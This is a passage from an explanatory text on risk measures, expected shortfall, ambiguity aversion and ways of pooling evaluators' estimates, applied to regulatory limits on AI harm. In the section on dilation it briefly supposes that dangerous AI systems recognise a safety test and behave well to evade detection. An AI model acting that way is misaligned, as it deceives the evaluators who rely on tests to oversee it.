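*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) matches the axioms to features of the set of weights. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity, with a technical closure condition, are enough to write the risk measure as the largest weighted sum of losses over a set of lists of weights. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and translation invariance makes them add up to one. Delbaen's proof for infinitely many states also separates a cone from a point, but it needs a further continuity condition so that the weights obey the usual rules for adding infinitely many probabilities.

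In the simplest case there are two states, harm and no harm. The acceptance set is then a wedge in the plane, and its two edges correspond to the lowest and highest probabilities of harm in $\mathcal{Q}$. If these probabilities are equal, the wedge is a half-plane. If they are 0 and 1, it contains only the losses that are zero or negative in both states.

### When some distributions count less than others

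Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ is convex but not a cone, as with the Dutch nuclear rule. The proof still works, except that we can no longer replace $c$ with zero. Each distribution keeps its own constant, which is the highest expected loss that any acceptable loss has under it:

$$c(Q) = \sup_{X \in \mathcal{A}} E_Q[X], \qquad \rho(X) = \sup_Q\,\{E_Q[X] - c(Q)\}.$$

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the value the expression approaches if it has no maximum. Mathematicians call $c(Q)$ a *penalty*. A distribution with a large penalty rarely determines the risk, and one with an infinite penalty never does. A coherent measure either counts a distribution fully or ignores it because, as Föllmer and Weber point out, it allows only penalties of zero and infinity. If any acceptable loss had a positive expectation under $Q$, its multiples, which are also acceptable, would push $c(Q)$ up without limit.

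A regulator could also choose the distributions and constants directly. Carr, Geman and Madan (2001), in *Pricing and hedging in incomplete markets*, do this for investments by choosing a set of distributions and setting a floor on the expected payoff under each. For AI, a regulator might allow at most one expected death under its best estimate and at most 100 under a distribution in which the main safeguard has failed.

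The entropic risk measure has a smoother penalty. It uses the *relative entropy* of $Q$ with respect to a reference distribution $P$,

$$H(Q|P) = \sum_\omega Q(\omega) \log \frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The penalty is $H(Q|P)/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ makes it cheaper to move away from $P$. To find the worst distribution, define

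$$Q^*(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)\,e^{\beta X(\omega)}}{E_P[e^{\beta X}]}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

$$E_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\beta}H(Q|P) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E_P[e^{\beta X}] - \frac{1}{\beta}H(Q|Q^*).$$

The last term has its minimum value, zero, when $Q = Q^*$. The maximum is therefore $\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_P[e^{\beta X}]$, which is the formula for the entropic risk measure given earlier.

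The worst distribution $Q^*$ depends on the size of the possible losses. With $\beta = 1$ and a 0.1% chance of one death, $Q^*$ raises the probability to only about 0.27%. If the same event would kill ten people, $Q^*$ raises it to about 96%. The expected loss is then 9.6 deaths, and subtracting a penalty of 6.4 leaves a risk of about 3.1. The measure approaches the expected loss under $P$ as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the largest possible loss under $P$ as $\beta$ grows without limit.

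Föllmer and Weber also note that when losses are independent, their combined entropic risk is the sum of their separate risks. Two independent systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten people, have a combined risk of about 6.3. If the two systems always fail together, their combined risk is about 13.1. A regulator who uses this measure can add up the limits for separate systems, but only if the regulator knows that the systems are independent.

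### The distributions behind expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is coherent, so it must have a set of distributions too. At level $u$, the set contains every $Q$ that satisfies

$$Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{1-u} \quad \text{for every state } \omega.$$

The ratio $Q(\omega)/P(\omega)$, called the *density* of $Q$ relative to $P$, is at most $1/(1-u)$. At the 99% level, $u = 0.99$, so a state's probability under $Q$ can be at most 100 times its probability under $P$.

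Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove this without advanced tools. With finitely many states, we look for the distribution in the set with the highest expected loss. Moving probability from a smaller loss to a larger one raises the expectation, so we give the worst state as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches one. The cap is $1/(1-u)$ times each state's probability under $P$, so the states we have filled account for exactly $1-u$ of the probability under $P$, counting only part of the last state if necessary. The expectation is therefore the average loss in the worst $1-u$ of cases, which is ES.

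For the system with two kinds of incident, the calculation at the 99% level is:

| State | Loss in deaths | Probability under $P$ | Highest probability allowed | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 98.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Contained incident | 10 | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Severe incident | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss under the worst distribution is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 109$ deaths, the same figure we got by averaging the tail.

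### A single harm and a factor of 40

Many AI thresholds concern one harm that either happens or does not. Suppose it has probability $p$ under $P$ and size $L$. The worst distribution raises $p$ as far as the cap allows, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_u(X) = L \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{1-u}\right).$$

At 97.5%, the level that international bank rules use for market risk, $1/(1-u)$ is 40. A probability of 0.1% becomes 4%, 0.5% becomes 20%, and 2% becomes 80%. From 2.5% upwards, ES equals $L$, so it is the same for a harm with a 3% chance as for one that is certain.

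Below that point, ES is 40 times the expected loss. If a regulator replaces a 1% limit on $p$ with a requirement that ES be at most 1% of $L$, the highest permitted $p$ falls to 0.025%. All three evaluators in the earlier example would then reject the system, including the one who estimated the risk at 0.1%. But the regulator could have achieved the same result by lowering the original limit to 0.025%. If it instead sets the ES limit at 40% of $L$, the highest permitted $p$ is still 1%.

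ES and expected loss can rank two single harms differently only if at least one has a probability above 2.5%. For example, a 50% chance of two deaths has an expected loss of 1 and an ES of 2, while a 1% chance of fifty deaths has an expected loss of 0.5 and an ES of 20. For the rare harms that frontier AI developers worry about most, both probabilities would usually be far below 2.5%, so the rankings would agree. ES is more useful when one system can cause harms of several sizes, because it puts more weight on the worst of them.

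### Coherence without caution

The expected loss under $P$ is a coherent risk measure. Its set of distributions is $\{P\}$, and subadditivity holds as an equality because expectations add. So a regulator's risk measure can satisfy all four axioms without giving extra weight to tail losses or accounting for ambiguity about $P$.

A coherent risk measure can still ignore severe incidents. For example, a developer could use the expected loss under a distribution that gives contained incidents a 1% chance and severe ones no chance. Under this coherent measure, the system above has a risk of 0.1 deaths. To exclude such cases, Delbaen separately defines a coherent measure as *relevant* if every event that is possible under $P$ has a positive risk. With finitely many states, this means that each possible state has a positive probability under at least one distribution in the set.

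At the other extreme, the set could contain every distribution. The risk is then the largest loss in any state, and few AI systems would pass a test based on it. For this system, the risk is 1,000 deaths whether the severe incident has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

Fröhlich and Williamson show that a coherent measure is never below the expected loss under $P$ exactly when $P$ is in its set. A regulator can therefore require, as a minimum, that the set include $P$, but how far it should extend beyond $P$ is still a choice. They also consider whether an objective rule for combining risk measures could remove that choice, and find essentially as many legitimate combination rules as risk measures.

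### Are the distributions anyone's beliefs?

We derived the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$ from a geometric argument about acceptable losses, not from any evaluator's beliefs. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions as "taking the role of stress tests", and *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) refers to a set of "plausible stress measures". On this reading, each distribution is a deliberately harsh test that the system has to pass. Bank regulators similarly added a "stressed" VaR after the 2008 financial crisis, based on periods of severe market trouble.

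*Measuring Model Risk* (2013) instead interprets the set as a decision-maker's priors. This gives the same formula as maxmin expected utility, the economic theory in which people judge each option by its worst plausible distribution. Both theories lead to the same choices when they use the same set, so someone who ranks losses by a coherent risk measure behaves as if they held several priors.

For ES, it is hard to take the set of distributions literally as the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability of harm at 0.5%. At the 97.5% level, the set contains every probability from 0 to 20%. The upper end is ten times the most pessimistic of the three evaluators' estimates, and at the lower end harm is impossible. In the example with two kinds of incident, an incident is certain under the worst distribution, although the evaluator believes there is a 98.9% chance of none.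 Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated" ambiguity, because the decision-maker has one distribution and adds the others artificially.

We may not be able to tell which reading is right from what a regulator approves. An official who trusts $P$ completely but cares only about the average of the worst 2.5% of cases would approve the same systems as one who thinks every distribution in the ES set is plausible and acts on the worst one. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2012), in *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large*, make a similar point about choice under ambiguity, showing that the same preferences can have several representations with different sets of priors. They take no position on whether the priors they derive reflect beliefs, attitudes to ambiguity or both.

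The set should shrink as evaluators learn more if it represents doubt, but not necessarily if it represents a safety margin. ES behaves like a safety margin. If the regulator uses the three evaluators' average of 0.87% as $p$, the 97.5% ES is about 35% of $L$, the same as for the well-understood machine with the same average risk. The factor of 40 is the same after millions of trials as after none, so it does not measure ambiguity.

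ES also gives no protection against a harm that $P$ gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by forty still gives zero. Delbaen acknowledges that regulators and the firms they supervise may hold very different probabilities, but suggests that they need to agree only on which events are possible. Even this may be too much to expect for AI, because there may be harms that nobody has thought of yet.

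Evaluators' opinions enter the set only if someone adds them. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) develops one way to do this, called Max-ES, which computes ES separately under each of several distributions and takes the highest result. Max-ES is still coherent, because each ES is a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, and the highest of them is the worst case over all those sets combined. Under the three evaluators' distributions, the 97.5% ES is 4%, 20% and 80% of $L$, so Max-ES is 80%. The well-understood machine stays at about 35%. The gap between the two now comes from the evaluators' disagreement, while the factor of 40 applies to both.

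## Is it rational to act on the worst-case expectation?

The axioms of coherence let a regulator act on a single distribution or on the worst of several. The main argument for using several distributions comes from decision theory and starts with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, and loses 1 if the bet fails:

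| Bet | Loss if red | Loss if black | Loss if yellow | Worst-case expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Many people choose the bet on red from the first pair and the bet on black or yellow from the second. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know.

No single probability distribution fits both choices. Someone who minimises expected loss and prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must think that $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. Preferring a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow requires $P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow})$, so $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$, which contradicts the first inequality.

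The choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, which Leonard Savage made central to his theory of rational choice in 1954. If two options have the same result in some states, changing that shared result should not change which option is better. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow. If both win on yellow instead, they become the last two bets in the table, so someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black should also prefer the bet on red or yellow to the bet on black or yellow.

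The choices do fit a set of priors containing every distribution that gives red a probability of one third and black anything from zero to two thirds. The last column of the table shows the worst-case expectations over this set, and a player who minimises them chooses as Ellsberg expected. A regulator with similar preferences would rather approve the well-understood machine with a 0.87% risk than the AI system whose three risk estimates differ but average 0.87%.

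### Two axioms in place of one

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) identifies the axioms that lead to this behaviour. In the paper's setting, people can mix two options by tossing a possibly biased coin to choose between them. Under the usual *independence* axiom, if $f$ is better than $g$, then a mixture of $f$ with any third option $h$ should be better than a mixture of $g$ with $h$ in the same proportions.

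Independence is a problem because it rules out any benefit from hedging. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally attractive, and each has a worst-case expectation of 1. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them loses with probability exactly two thirds, however many of the sixty balls are black. Independence implies that the coin toss is no better than either bet, but someone who dislikes ambiguity would prefer it.

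Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker conditions:

- *Certainty independence* requires the ranking to survive mixing only if $h$ has the same result in every state. Such an option cannot hedge anything. They add that people can picture a mixture with a sure thing more easily than one with another gamble, so they are less likely to change their minds about it.
- *Uncertainty aversion* means that if two options are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

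The other axioms are routine. The person can rank all options consistently, small enough changes do not overturn a strict preference, an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent between everything. Together, these conditions hold exactly when the person ranks options by

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} E_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of priors. This is *maxmin expected utility*.

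If the loss is negative utility, $X = -u(f)$, then maximising the lowest expected utility is the same as minimising the worst-case expectation of $X$, which is a coherent risk measure. Certainty independence gives positive homogeneity and translation invariance, and uncertainty aversion gives subadditivity. Gilboa and Schmeidler then use a separating hyperplane to find the priors, essentially as in the proof for coherent measures that Artzner and colleagues published thirteen years later.

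The utility function resolves the objection that coherent measures count harm in strict proportion to its size. For example, a regulator could let $X$ be the square of the number of deaths, in the spirit of the Dutch nuclear rule, and still apply a worst-case expectation to it.

Like the axioms of coherence, these conditions also allow a single prior, because uncertainty aversion permits indifference to hedging.

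### Two less extreme rules

Because maxmin gives every prior in the set full weight, a single far-fetched estimate can decide the outcome. Maxmin also does not separate information from temperament, since a wide set might mean that the evaluators know little or that the regulator is cautious. Several other rules are less extreme, including some based on regret or on a mixture of the best and worst cases.

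*Variational preferences*, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 2006, attach a penalty $c(P)$ to each prior:

$$\rho(X) = \max_P\,\{E_P[X] - c(P)\}.$$

This is the penalty form of a convex risk measure, applied to utility. It separates which priors to consider from how seriously to take each one. If the harm that the three evaluators are assessing would kill 1,000 people, their estimates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% imply 1, 5 and 20 expected deaths. If the regulator doubts the third evaluator and sets a penalty of 12 deaths on that estimate alone, the risk is 8 instead of 20. If the harm would kill 10,000 people and the penalty stays the same, the risk is 188 instead of 200, so the doubtful estimate matters more as the stakes grow because the penalty reduces it by a smaller proportion.

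Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, defend a different rule, which they had introduced in 2005. The *smooth model* gives each prior a weight $\mu_i$ and ranks options by

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\phi\big(E_{P_i}[X]\big),$$

where lower is better and $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this reduces to an ordinary average. If it curves upwards, high estimates count for more than low ones. The weights describe what the person believes about the priors, and the curvature describes how much the person dislikes ambiguity. Two regulators can therefore agree on the evidence but differ in caution, which maxmin cannot express.

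With equal weights and $\phi(x) = x^2$, the three evaluators' estimates give

$$\sqrt{\frac{(0.1\%)^2 + (0.5\%)^2 + (2\%)^2}{3}} \approx 1.19\%,$$

where the square root converts the result back into a probability. The AI system now exceeds the 1% limit, while the well-understood machine stays at 0.87%. A more sharply curved $\phi$ would bring the figure closer to 2%. But the regulator has to supply the weights, and someone who cannot say how likely a harm is may find it just as hard to say how likely each evaluator is to be right.

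### The Bayesian criticism

Bayesians hold that a rational person acts on one probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) make the Bayesian case against all the rules above. They count a choice as rational if people would still stand by it after hearing its consequences explained. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because the player chooses once, and that in a sequence of decisions the same preferences lead to behaviour most economists would find embarrassing.

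One of their examples involves money already spent. Before the draw, a player may pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. The player then learns whether it is yellow and, if not, bets on red or black to win 10. Suppose the player has the maxmin preferences above and always carries out the plan that looked best at the start. If the fee is 3, the best plan is to pay it and then bet on black, because winning on both black and yellow removes the ambiguity. If the fee is more than about 3.33, the best plan is to refuse it and then bet on red. When betting, the player has the same information and possible winnings in both cases. The only difference is the money already spent, which should not matter.

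Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's choices come from a good habit applied in the wrong place. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown chances, but nobody can influence Ellsberg's urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is sensible when someone better informed may act against your interests, but they would analyse such situations with game theory.

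This concession matters for AI because a regulator often faces that situation. A developer knows more about its system than the regulator and, as Koessler and colleagues note, has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate. Criminals can look for any weakness the safeguards leave. A Bayesian regulator could therefore be pessimistic about both without disliking ambiguity. The Bayesian criticism still applies fully to accidents that involve no opponent.

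*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in 2009. The editors invited prominent researchers in the field to respond (Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues, 2009, *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*). The respondents differ in how much they concede.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that consistency is not enough for rationality. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. In another of their examples, a health official must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others, with no good estimate of either number. The official could pick probabilities arbitrarily and maximise expected utility, but could hardly defend the decision to bereaved parents. Gilboa and colleagues think it more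 rational to admit ignorance, and then either follow a default or plan for the worst case (maxmin). They concede that neither is perfectly rational, since defaults favour the status quo and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle.

This is a good argument against inventing a probability. But a set of priors needs bounds, and a regulator with no basis for choosing 0.87% may have no better basis for choosing 2% as the upper bound.

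In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices. Nehring holds that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust decisions rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. Because robustness depends on which options are available, Nehring is willing to give up some of the usual consistency conditions.

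A fourth position distinguishes two standards of rationality. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) calls a choice *objectively* rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively* rational if nobody can convince the person that it is wrong. In the paper's model, the first standard requires an option to be at least as good under every prior, and the second leads to maxmin. Under a 1% limit, the three evaluators disagree about whether the AI system is acceptable, so the first standard gives no answer. Maxmin gives one, but so would the average, which also respects every comparison on which all the evaluators agree. Choosing the worst case over the average therefore requires a further commitment to caution.

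### When a good test result makes things worse

Evidence can also widen a set of probabilities, whatever the result turns out to be. Statisticians call this *dilation*. Another of Ellsberg's experiments, which Gilboa and colleagues discuss, provides a simple case. The first urn has 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and the second has 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the same two colours. Someone draws a ball from each and tells us only that the colours match. If a share $q$ of the second urn is black, then

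$$P(\text{first ball black} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q)} = q.$$

The probability that the first ball is black was exactly 50%, but it could now be anything from 0 to 100%. The same would be true if the colours had differed.

Gilboa and colleagues consider such combined events contrived, since a player who bets on one urn never sees a ball from the other. But dilation can also arise with an ordinary safety test. Suppose every evaluator agrees that a system has exactly a 1% chance of being dangerous. A test wrongly flags 20% of safe systems. It may flag 90% of dangerous ones, or only 5% if they can recognise the test and behave well. If we update under each assumption separately, the possible risks are:

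| Test result | Risk if the test catches 90% | Risk if the test catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 1% | 1% |
| System passes | 0.13% | 1.19% |
| System flagged | 4.3% | 0.25% |

With a 1% limit on the worst-case risk, the system is acceptable before the test but unacceptable after passing it. A Bayesian who considered the two detection rates equally likely would instead lower the risk estimate to about 0.66%.

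The evaluators already had doubts about the test before the result, but these didn't affect the estimated risk. For any detection rate, the risks after a pass and after a flag average 1%, weighted by how likely each result is. Once the result is known, only one of those risks applies, and it depends on the detection rate. If the test might be misleading, it is reasonable not to be reassured by a pass, but it is harder to defend rejecting a system *because* it passed. A regulator who uses worst-case expectations should find out how well a test works on dangerous systems before using it to make decisions.

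### A pilot that reverses the plan

The wider set can also overturn a decision that everyone supported. Epstein and Schneider (2002) show this in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* with a version of Ellsberg's urn, and the same proportions work for a two-stage release.

A developer plans a pilot, followed by a general release. The system may have a familiar weakness or a new one, but not both. Either would lead to the same severe harm unless the developer installs the matching safeguard, and it can install only one. All evaluators put the probability of the familiar weakness at 1%. Their estimates for the new one range from 0.5% to 1.5%. The pilot will show whether the system has a weakness, but not which one. Pilot customers keep their copies, so the developer cannot withdraw the system.

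1. *Before the pilot.* If the developer guards against the new weakness, harm can come only from the familiar one, with a probability of exactly 1%. If the developer guards against the familiar weakness, harm can come only from the new one, with a probability of up to 1.5%. The better plan is to guard against the new weakness.
2. *The pilot reveals a weakness.* Let $n$ be the probability of the new weakness in per cent. The chance that the weakness is the familiar one is now $1/(1+n)$, which ranges from 40% to 67%. The chance that it is the new one is $n/(1+n)$, which ranges from 33% to 60%.
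3. *The developer reconsiders.* Guarding against the new weakness now leaves a worst-case risk of 67%, while guarding against the familiar one leaves 60%. The developer switches.

If the pilot had revealed no weakness, the two safeguards would have been equally good. So guarding against the familiar weakness is at least as good after every possible result, but looks worse before the pilot. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. It occurs here because once the pilot rules out the case with no weakness, the other two probabilities must add up to one, so uncertainty about the probability of the new weakness becomes uncertainty about the probability of the familiar one as well.

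A developer who does not foresee the switch can waste money. If the original plan requires a small non-refundable fee, the developer pays it, runs the pilot, and then installs the other safeguard. The developer ends up worse off in every state than if they had chosen that safeguard at the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider such a choice irrational, and their critic Siniscalchi agrees in *Two out of three ain't bad*.

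A developer who does foresee the switch might skip the pilot, or even pay to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this just as embarrassing, since a statistician should not refuse free data. Siniscalchi disagrees because he sees the developer as weighing the value of information against the value of commitment. If the developer could bind itself to a plan in advance, the pilot could never do harm, because one possible plan is to ignore the result. Giving up information to keep a plan does not show a dislike of information, just as preferring a gamble with an average payoff of 5 to a certain payoff of 2 does not show a liking for risk.

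In this example the pilot has no value even to a developer who can commit, because the best plan is the same whatever the result. Siniscalchi makes the same criticism of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example and changes it so that the information would be useful. The inability to commit then cancels all of the information's benefit, though in a richer example it cancels only part. This answers the charge that ambiguity makes people dislike information, but regulators still have a practical problem if developers have reasons to avoid pilots.

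A third response is to keep the plan and adjust the priors. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose updating in whatever way keeps the original plan optimal. Here the developer could discard every prior that gives the new weakness a probability below about 0.67%, which lowers the worst case for the original plan to 60% and removes the reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the developer then interprets the same evidence differently depending on what it had planned to do. Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings.

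In his summary, a theory can do only two of three things: allow any attitude to ambiguity, make decisions depend only on what may still happen, and guarantee that people carry out their plans.

### Priors that fit the stages

Epstein and Schneider keep the last two and restrict the set of priors. They call a set *rectangular* if we can take the probabilities of the pilot's results from one prior and the probabilities after each result from other priors, and always get a distribution in the set.

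The developer's set is not rectangular. If the new weakness has a probability of 1.5%, the total chance of a weakness is 2.5%. If it has a probability of 0.5%, the chance that a weakness is the familiar one is two thirds. Combining the two gives the familiar weakness a probability of $2.5\% \times \tfrac23 \approx 1.67\%$, which no evaluator believes. To make the set rectangular, we have to add this distribution and all the others that we can build in the same way. The worst-case risks become:

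| When the developer decides | Guard against the new weakness | Guard against the familiar weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot, original set | 1% | 1.5% |
| Before the pilot, rectangular set | 1.67% | 1.5% |
| After the pilot reveals a weakness, either set | 67% | 60% |

With the rectangular set, the developer prefers to guard against the familiar weakness from the start and has no reason to switch later. Epstein and Schneider prove more generally that people who follow the maxmin axioms at every stage are dynamically consistent exactly when their set of priors is rectangular and they update each prior by Bayes' rule. With such a set, a regulator can work backwards, finding the worst-case risk after each possible result and then the worst-case probabilities of the results.

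The drawback is that the regulator has to ignore a figure on which all the evaluators agree. They give the familiar weakness a probability of 1%, but the rectangular set allows anything from 0.6% to 1.67%. The upper figure combines a high chance of trouble, which requires new weaknesses to be common, with a high share of familiar weaknesses, which requires new ones to be rare. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the procedure as adding experts to a group until the set becomes rectangular, and the most pessimistic "expert" may then hold a view that no real evaluator would defend.

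Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their repair reverses the natural choice in Ellsberg's urn, and conclude that dynamic consistency is "problematic" in some settings. They consider it more natural when people's doubts concern one step at a time. An evaluator might say that each stage of a release has a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of harm if the earlier stages went well, and that the doubts about different stages are unrelated. Any combination of those figures is then plausible, so the set is already rectangular and needs no repair. Rectangularity is much less natural when one unknown quantity, such as the frequency of new weaknesses, affects several stages.

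Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what people expect to learn. If the pilot revealed only whether the system had the *familiar* weakness, the evaluators' original set would already be rectangular, and the enlarged one would not. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not work for some kinds of information and fail for others. The smooth model does not avoid this problem. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that it needs a similar condition.

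Under a 1% limit, whether the staged release is acceptable depends on who can change the plan. If the regulator approves the pilot on the condition that the developer guards against the new weakness whatever happens, the worst-case risk is 1% and the release is just acceptable. If the developer remains free to choose after the pilot, it will switch when it finds a weakness, so the worst-case risk at the start is 1.5% and the release fails. The release also fails with the rectangular set, because neither safeguard then meets the limit. Approving each stage on its own merits therefore differs from approving a complete plan, and a regulator has to say in advance which it is doing.

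Pilots are supposed to uncover surprises, but binding conditions may force a developer to follow a fixed plan even after learning something that nobody considered when writing it. It is safer to preserve the ability to withdraw the system. If the pilot customers had not kept their copies, the developer could have responded to any weakness by ending the release. That would have prevented the harm under every prior, and the choice between the two safeguards would not have mattered.

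## How should the estimates of several evaluators be combined?

When the priors come from evaluators, a regulator has to decide how much weight to give each evaluator. In the running example, the three estimates are 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, and the limit is 1%.

### Averages and unanimity

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the evaluators' probabilities:

$$P_0 = \sum_i \lambda_i P_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

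Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, interpret the weight $\lambda_i$ in two ways. It may express the regulator's confidence in evaluator $i$. It may also be the chance that evaluator $i$ has the true probabilities, if the regulator imagines that exactly one evaluator does.

The main argument for the linear pool is unanimity. If every evaluator thinks that $X$ is no riskier than $Y$, the regulator should think so too. For a regulator who minimises expected loss under a single distribution $P_0$, this forces $P_0$ to be a linear pool. Suppose it were not. The weighted averages of the evaluators' distributions form a convex set, so we can separate that set from $P_0$ with a flat surface, as in the proof for coherent measures. The surface corresponds to a loss $X$ and a constant $c$ with

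$$E_{P_i}[X] \le c < E_{P_0}[X] \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Every evaluator then considers $X$ no worse than a certain loss of $c$, and the regulator disagrees with all of them.

Unanimity does not determine the weights. In the running example, it only requires the pooled probability to be between 0.1% and 2%. Unanimity also assumes that everyone measures harm the same way. Crès and colleagues cite several impossibility results for combining people's probabilities and values at the same time. A regulator can avoid that problem by asking evaluators only how likely each outcome is and deciding for itself how bad it would be.

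The weights could come from track records, as Liu, Wei and Ye (2026) suggest in *Weighted Generalized Risk Measure and Risk Quadrangle* for financial analysts, whose forecasts can be checked against the market every day. For rare harms, the evidence builds up very slowly. Suppose a regulator starts with equal weights on the three evaluators, treats each weight as the chance that the evaluator is right, and updates by Bayes' rule. After one system runs for a year without the harm, the third evaluator's weight falls only from 33.3% to 33.0%. After a hundred comparable systems do the same, it falls to about 8%, and the pooled estimate for the next system is 0.40%, but nobody has that many comparable frontier systems to learn from.

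### The highest estimate

The regulator could instead use the worst-case expectation over the evaluators' distributions. This rule also respects unanimity, because if each evaluator's estimate for $X$ is at most their estimate for $Y$, then the highest estimate for $X$ is at most the highest estimate for $Y$. So unanimity is a reason to prefer the average only if the regulator has already decided to use a single distribution. Crès and colleagues doubt that a decision-maker should be sure that one probability is correct when the experts cannot agree.

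Under the maximum, a system passes only if it passes on every evaluator's figures, so the regulator's acceptance set is the overlap of the evaluators' acceptance sets. Under an average, the regulator accepts everything in the overlap and also some losses that one or more evaluators would reject. *A theory for combinations of risk measures* (2018) studies the acceptance sets of combined risk measures in general, including mixtures.

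The weakness of the maximum is that it doesn't depend on how many evaluators hold each view. In an example from Crès and colleagues, nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1. The range is 0.1 to 0.4, and would be the same if nine had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. If the event is a harm, the maximum is 0.4 in both cases, while the averages are 0.37 and 0.13.

### A set of weights

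Crès and colleagues propose a rule that covers both the average and the maximum. The regulator chooses a *set* $\Lambda$ of weight vectors and uses whichever of them gives the highest result:

$$\rho(X) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_i \lambda_i\,\rho_i(X),$$

where $\rho_i(X)$ is evaluator $i$'s own figure. (They work with utilities, so their formula has a minimum.) If $\Lambda$ has one member, this is a linear pool. If it contains every possible weighting, this is the maximum. A set in between can take account of numbers. For instance, if each of the ten experts must have a weight of at least 0.05, the risk is 0.385 when nine of them say 0.4 and 0.265 when only one does.

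Evaluators may be unsure themselves, and each may have a set of priors $\mathcal{C}_i$ instead of one distribution. The regulator could then ask for each evaluator's worst-case expectation and put these bottom-line figures into the formula. Or it could ask for the full sets, form every weighted average of their members with weights from $\Lambda$, and take the worst case over the result. Both methods give the same number, because for any fixed weights we can maximise each term separately:

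$$\max_{P_1 \in \mathcal{C}_1, \dots, P_n \in \mathcal{C}_n} \sum_i \lambda_i E_{P_i}[X] = \sum_i \lambda_i \max_{P_i \in \mathcal{C}_i} E_{P_i}[X].$$

Evaluators can therefore keep their full models private and report one figure for each loss. If the developer adds a safeguard, the loss changes and every evaluator has to supply a new figure, whereas a regulator with the full models could recalculate it without asking them.

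The theorem of Crès and colleagues identifies when a regulator must use a rule of this form. It assumes that the regulator and the evaluators all follow maxmin with the same utility function. The rule then holds exactly when the regulator satisfies a condition called *expert uncertainty aversion*. In terms of losses, for any $X$, any $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ and any weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to one,

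$$\text{if } \rho_i(X) \le \sum_k \alpha_k\,\rho_i(Y_k) \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } \rho(X) \le \sum_k \alpha_k\,\rho(Y_k).$$

With a single $Y$, this is ordinary unanimity. With several, it means that if every evaluator rates $X$ no higher than their own average rating of the other losses, the regulator must too.

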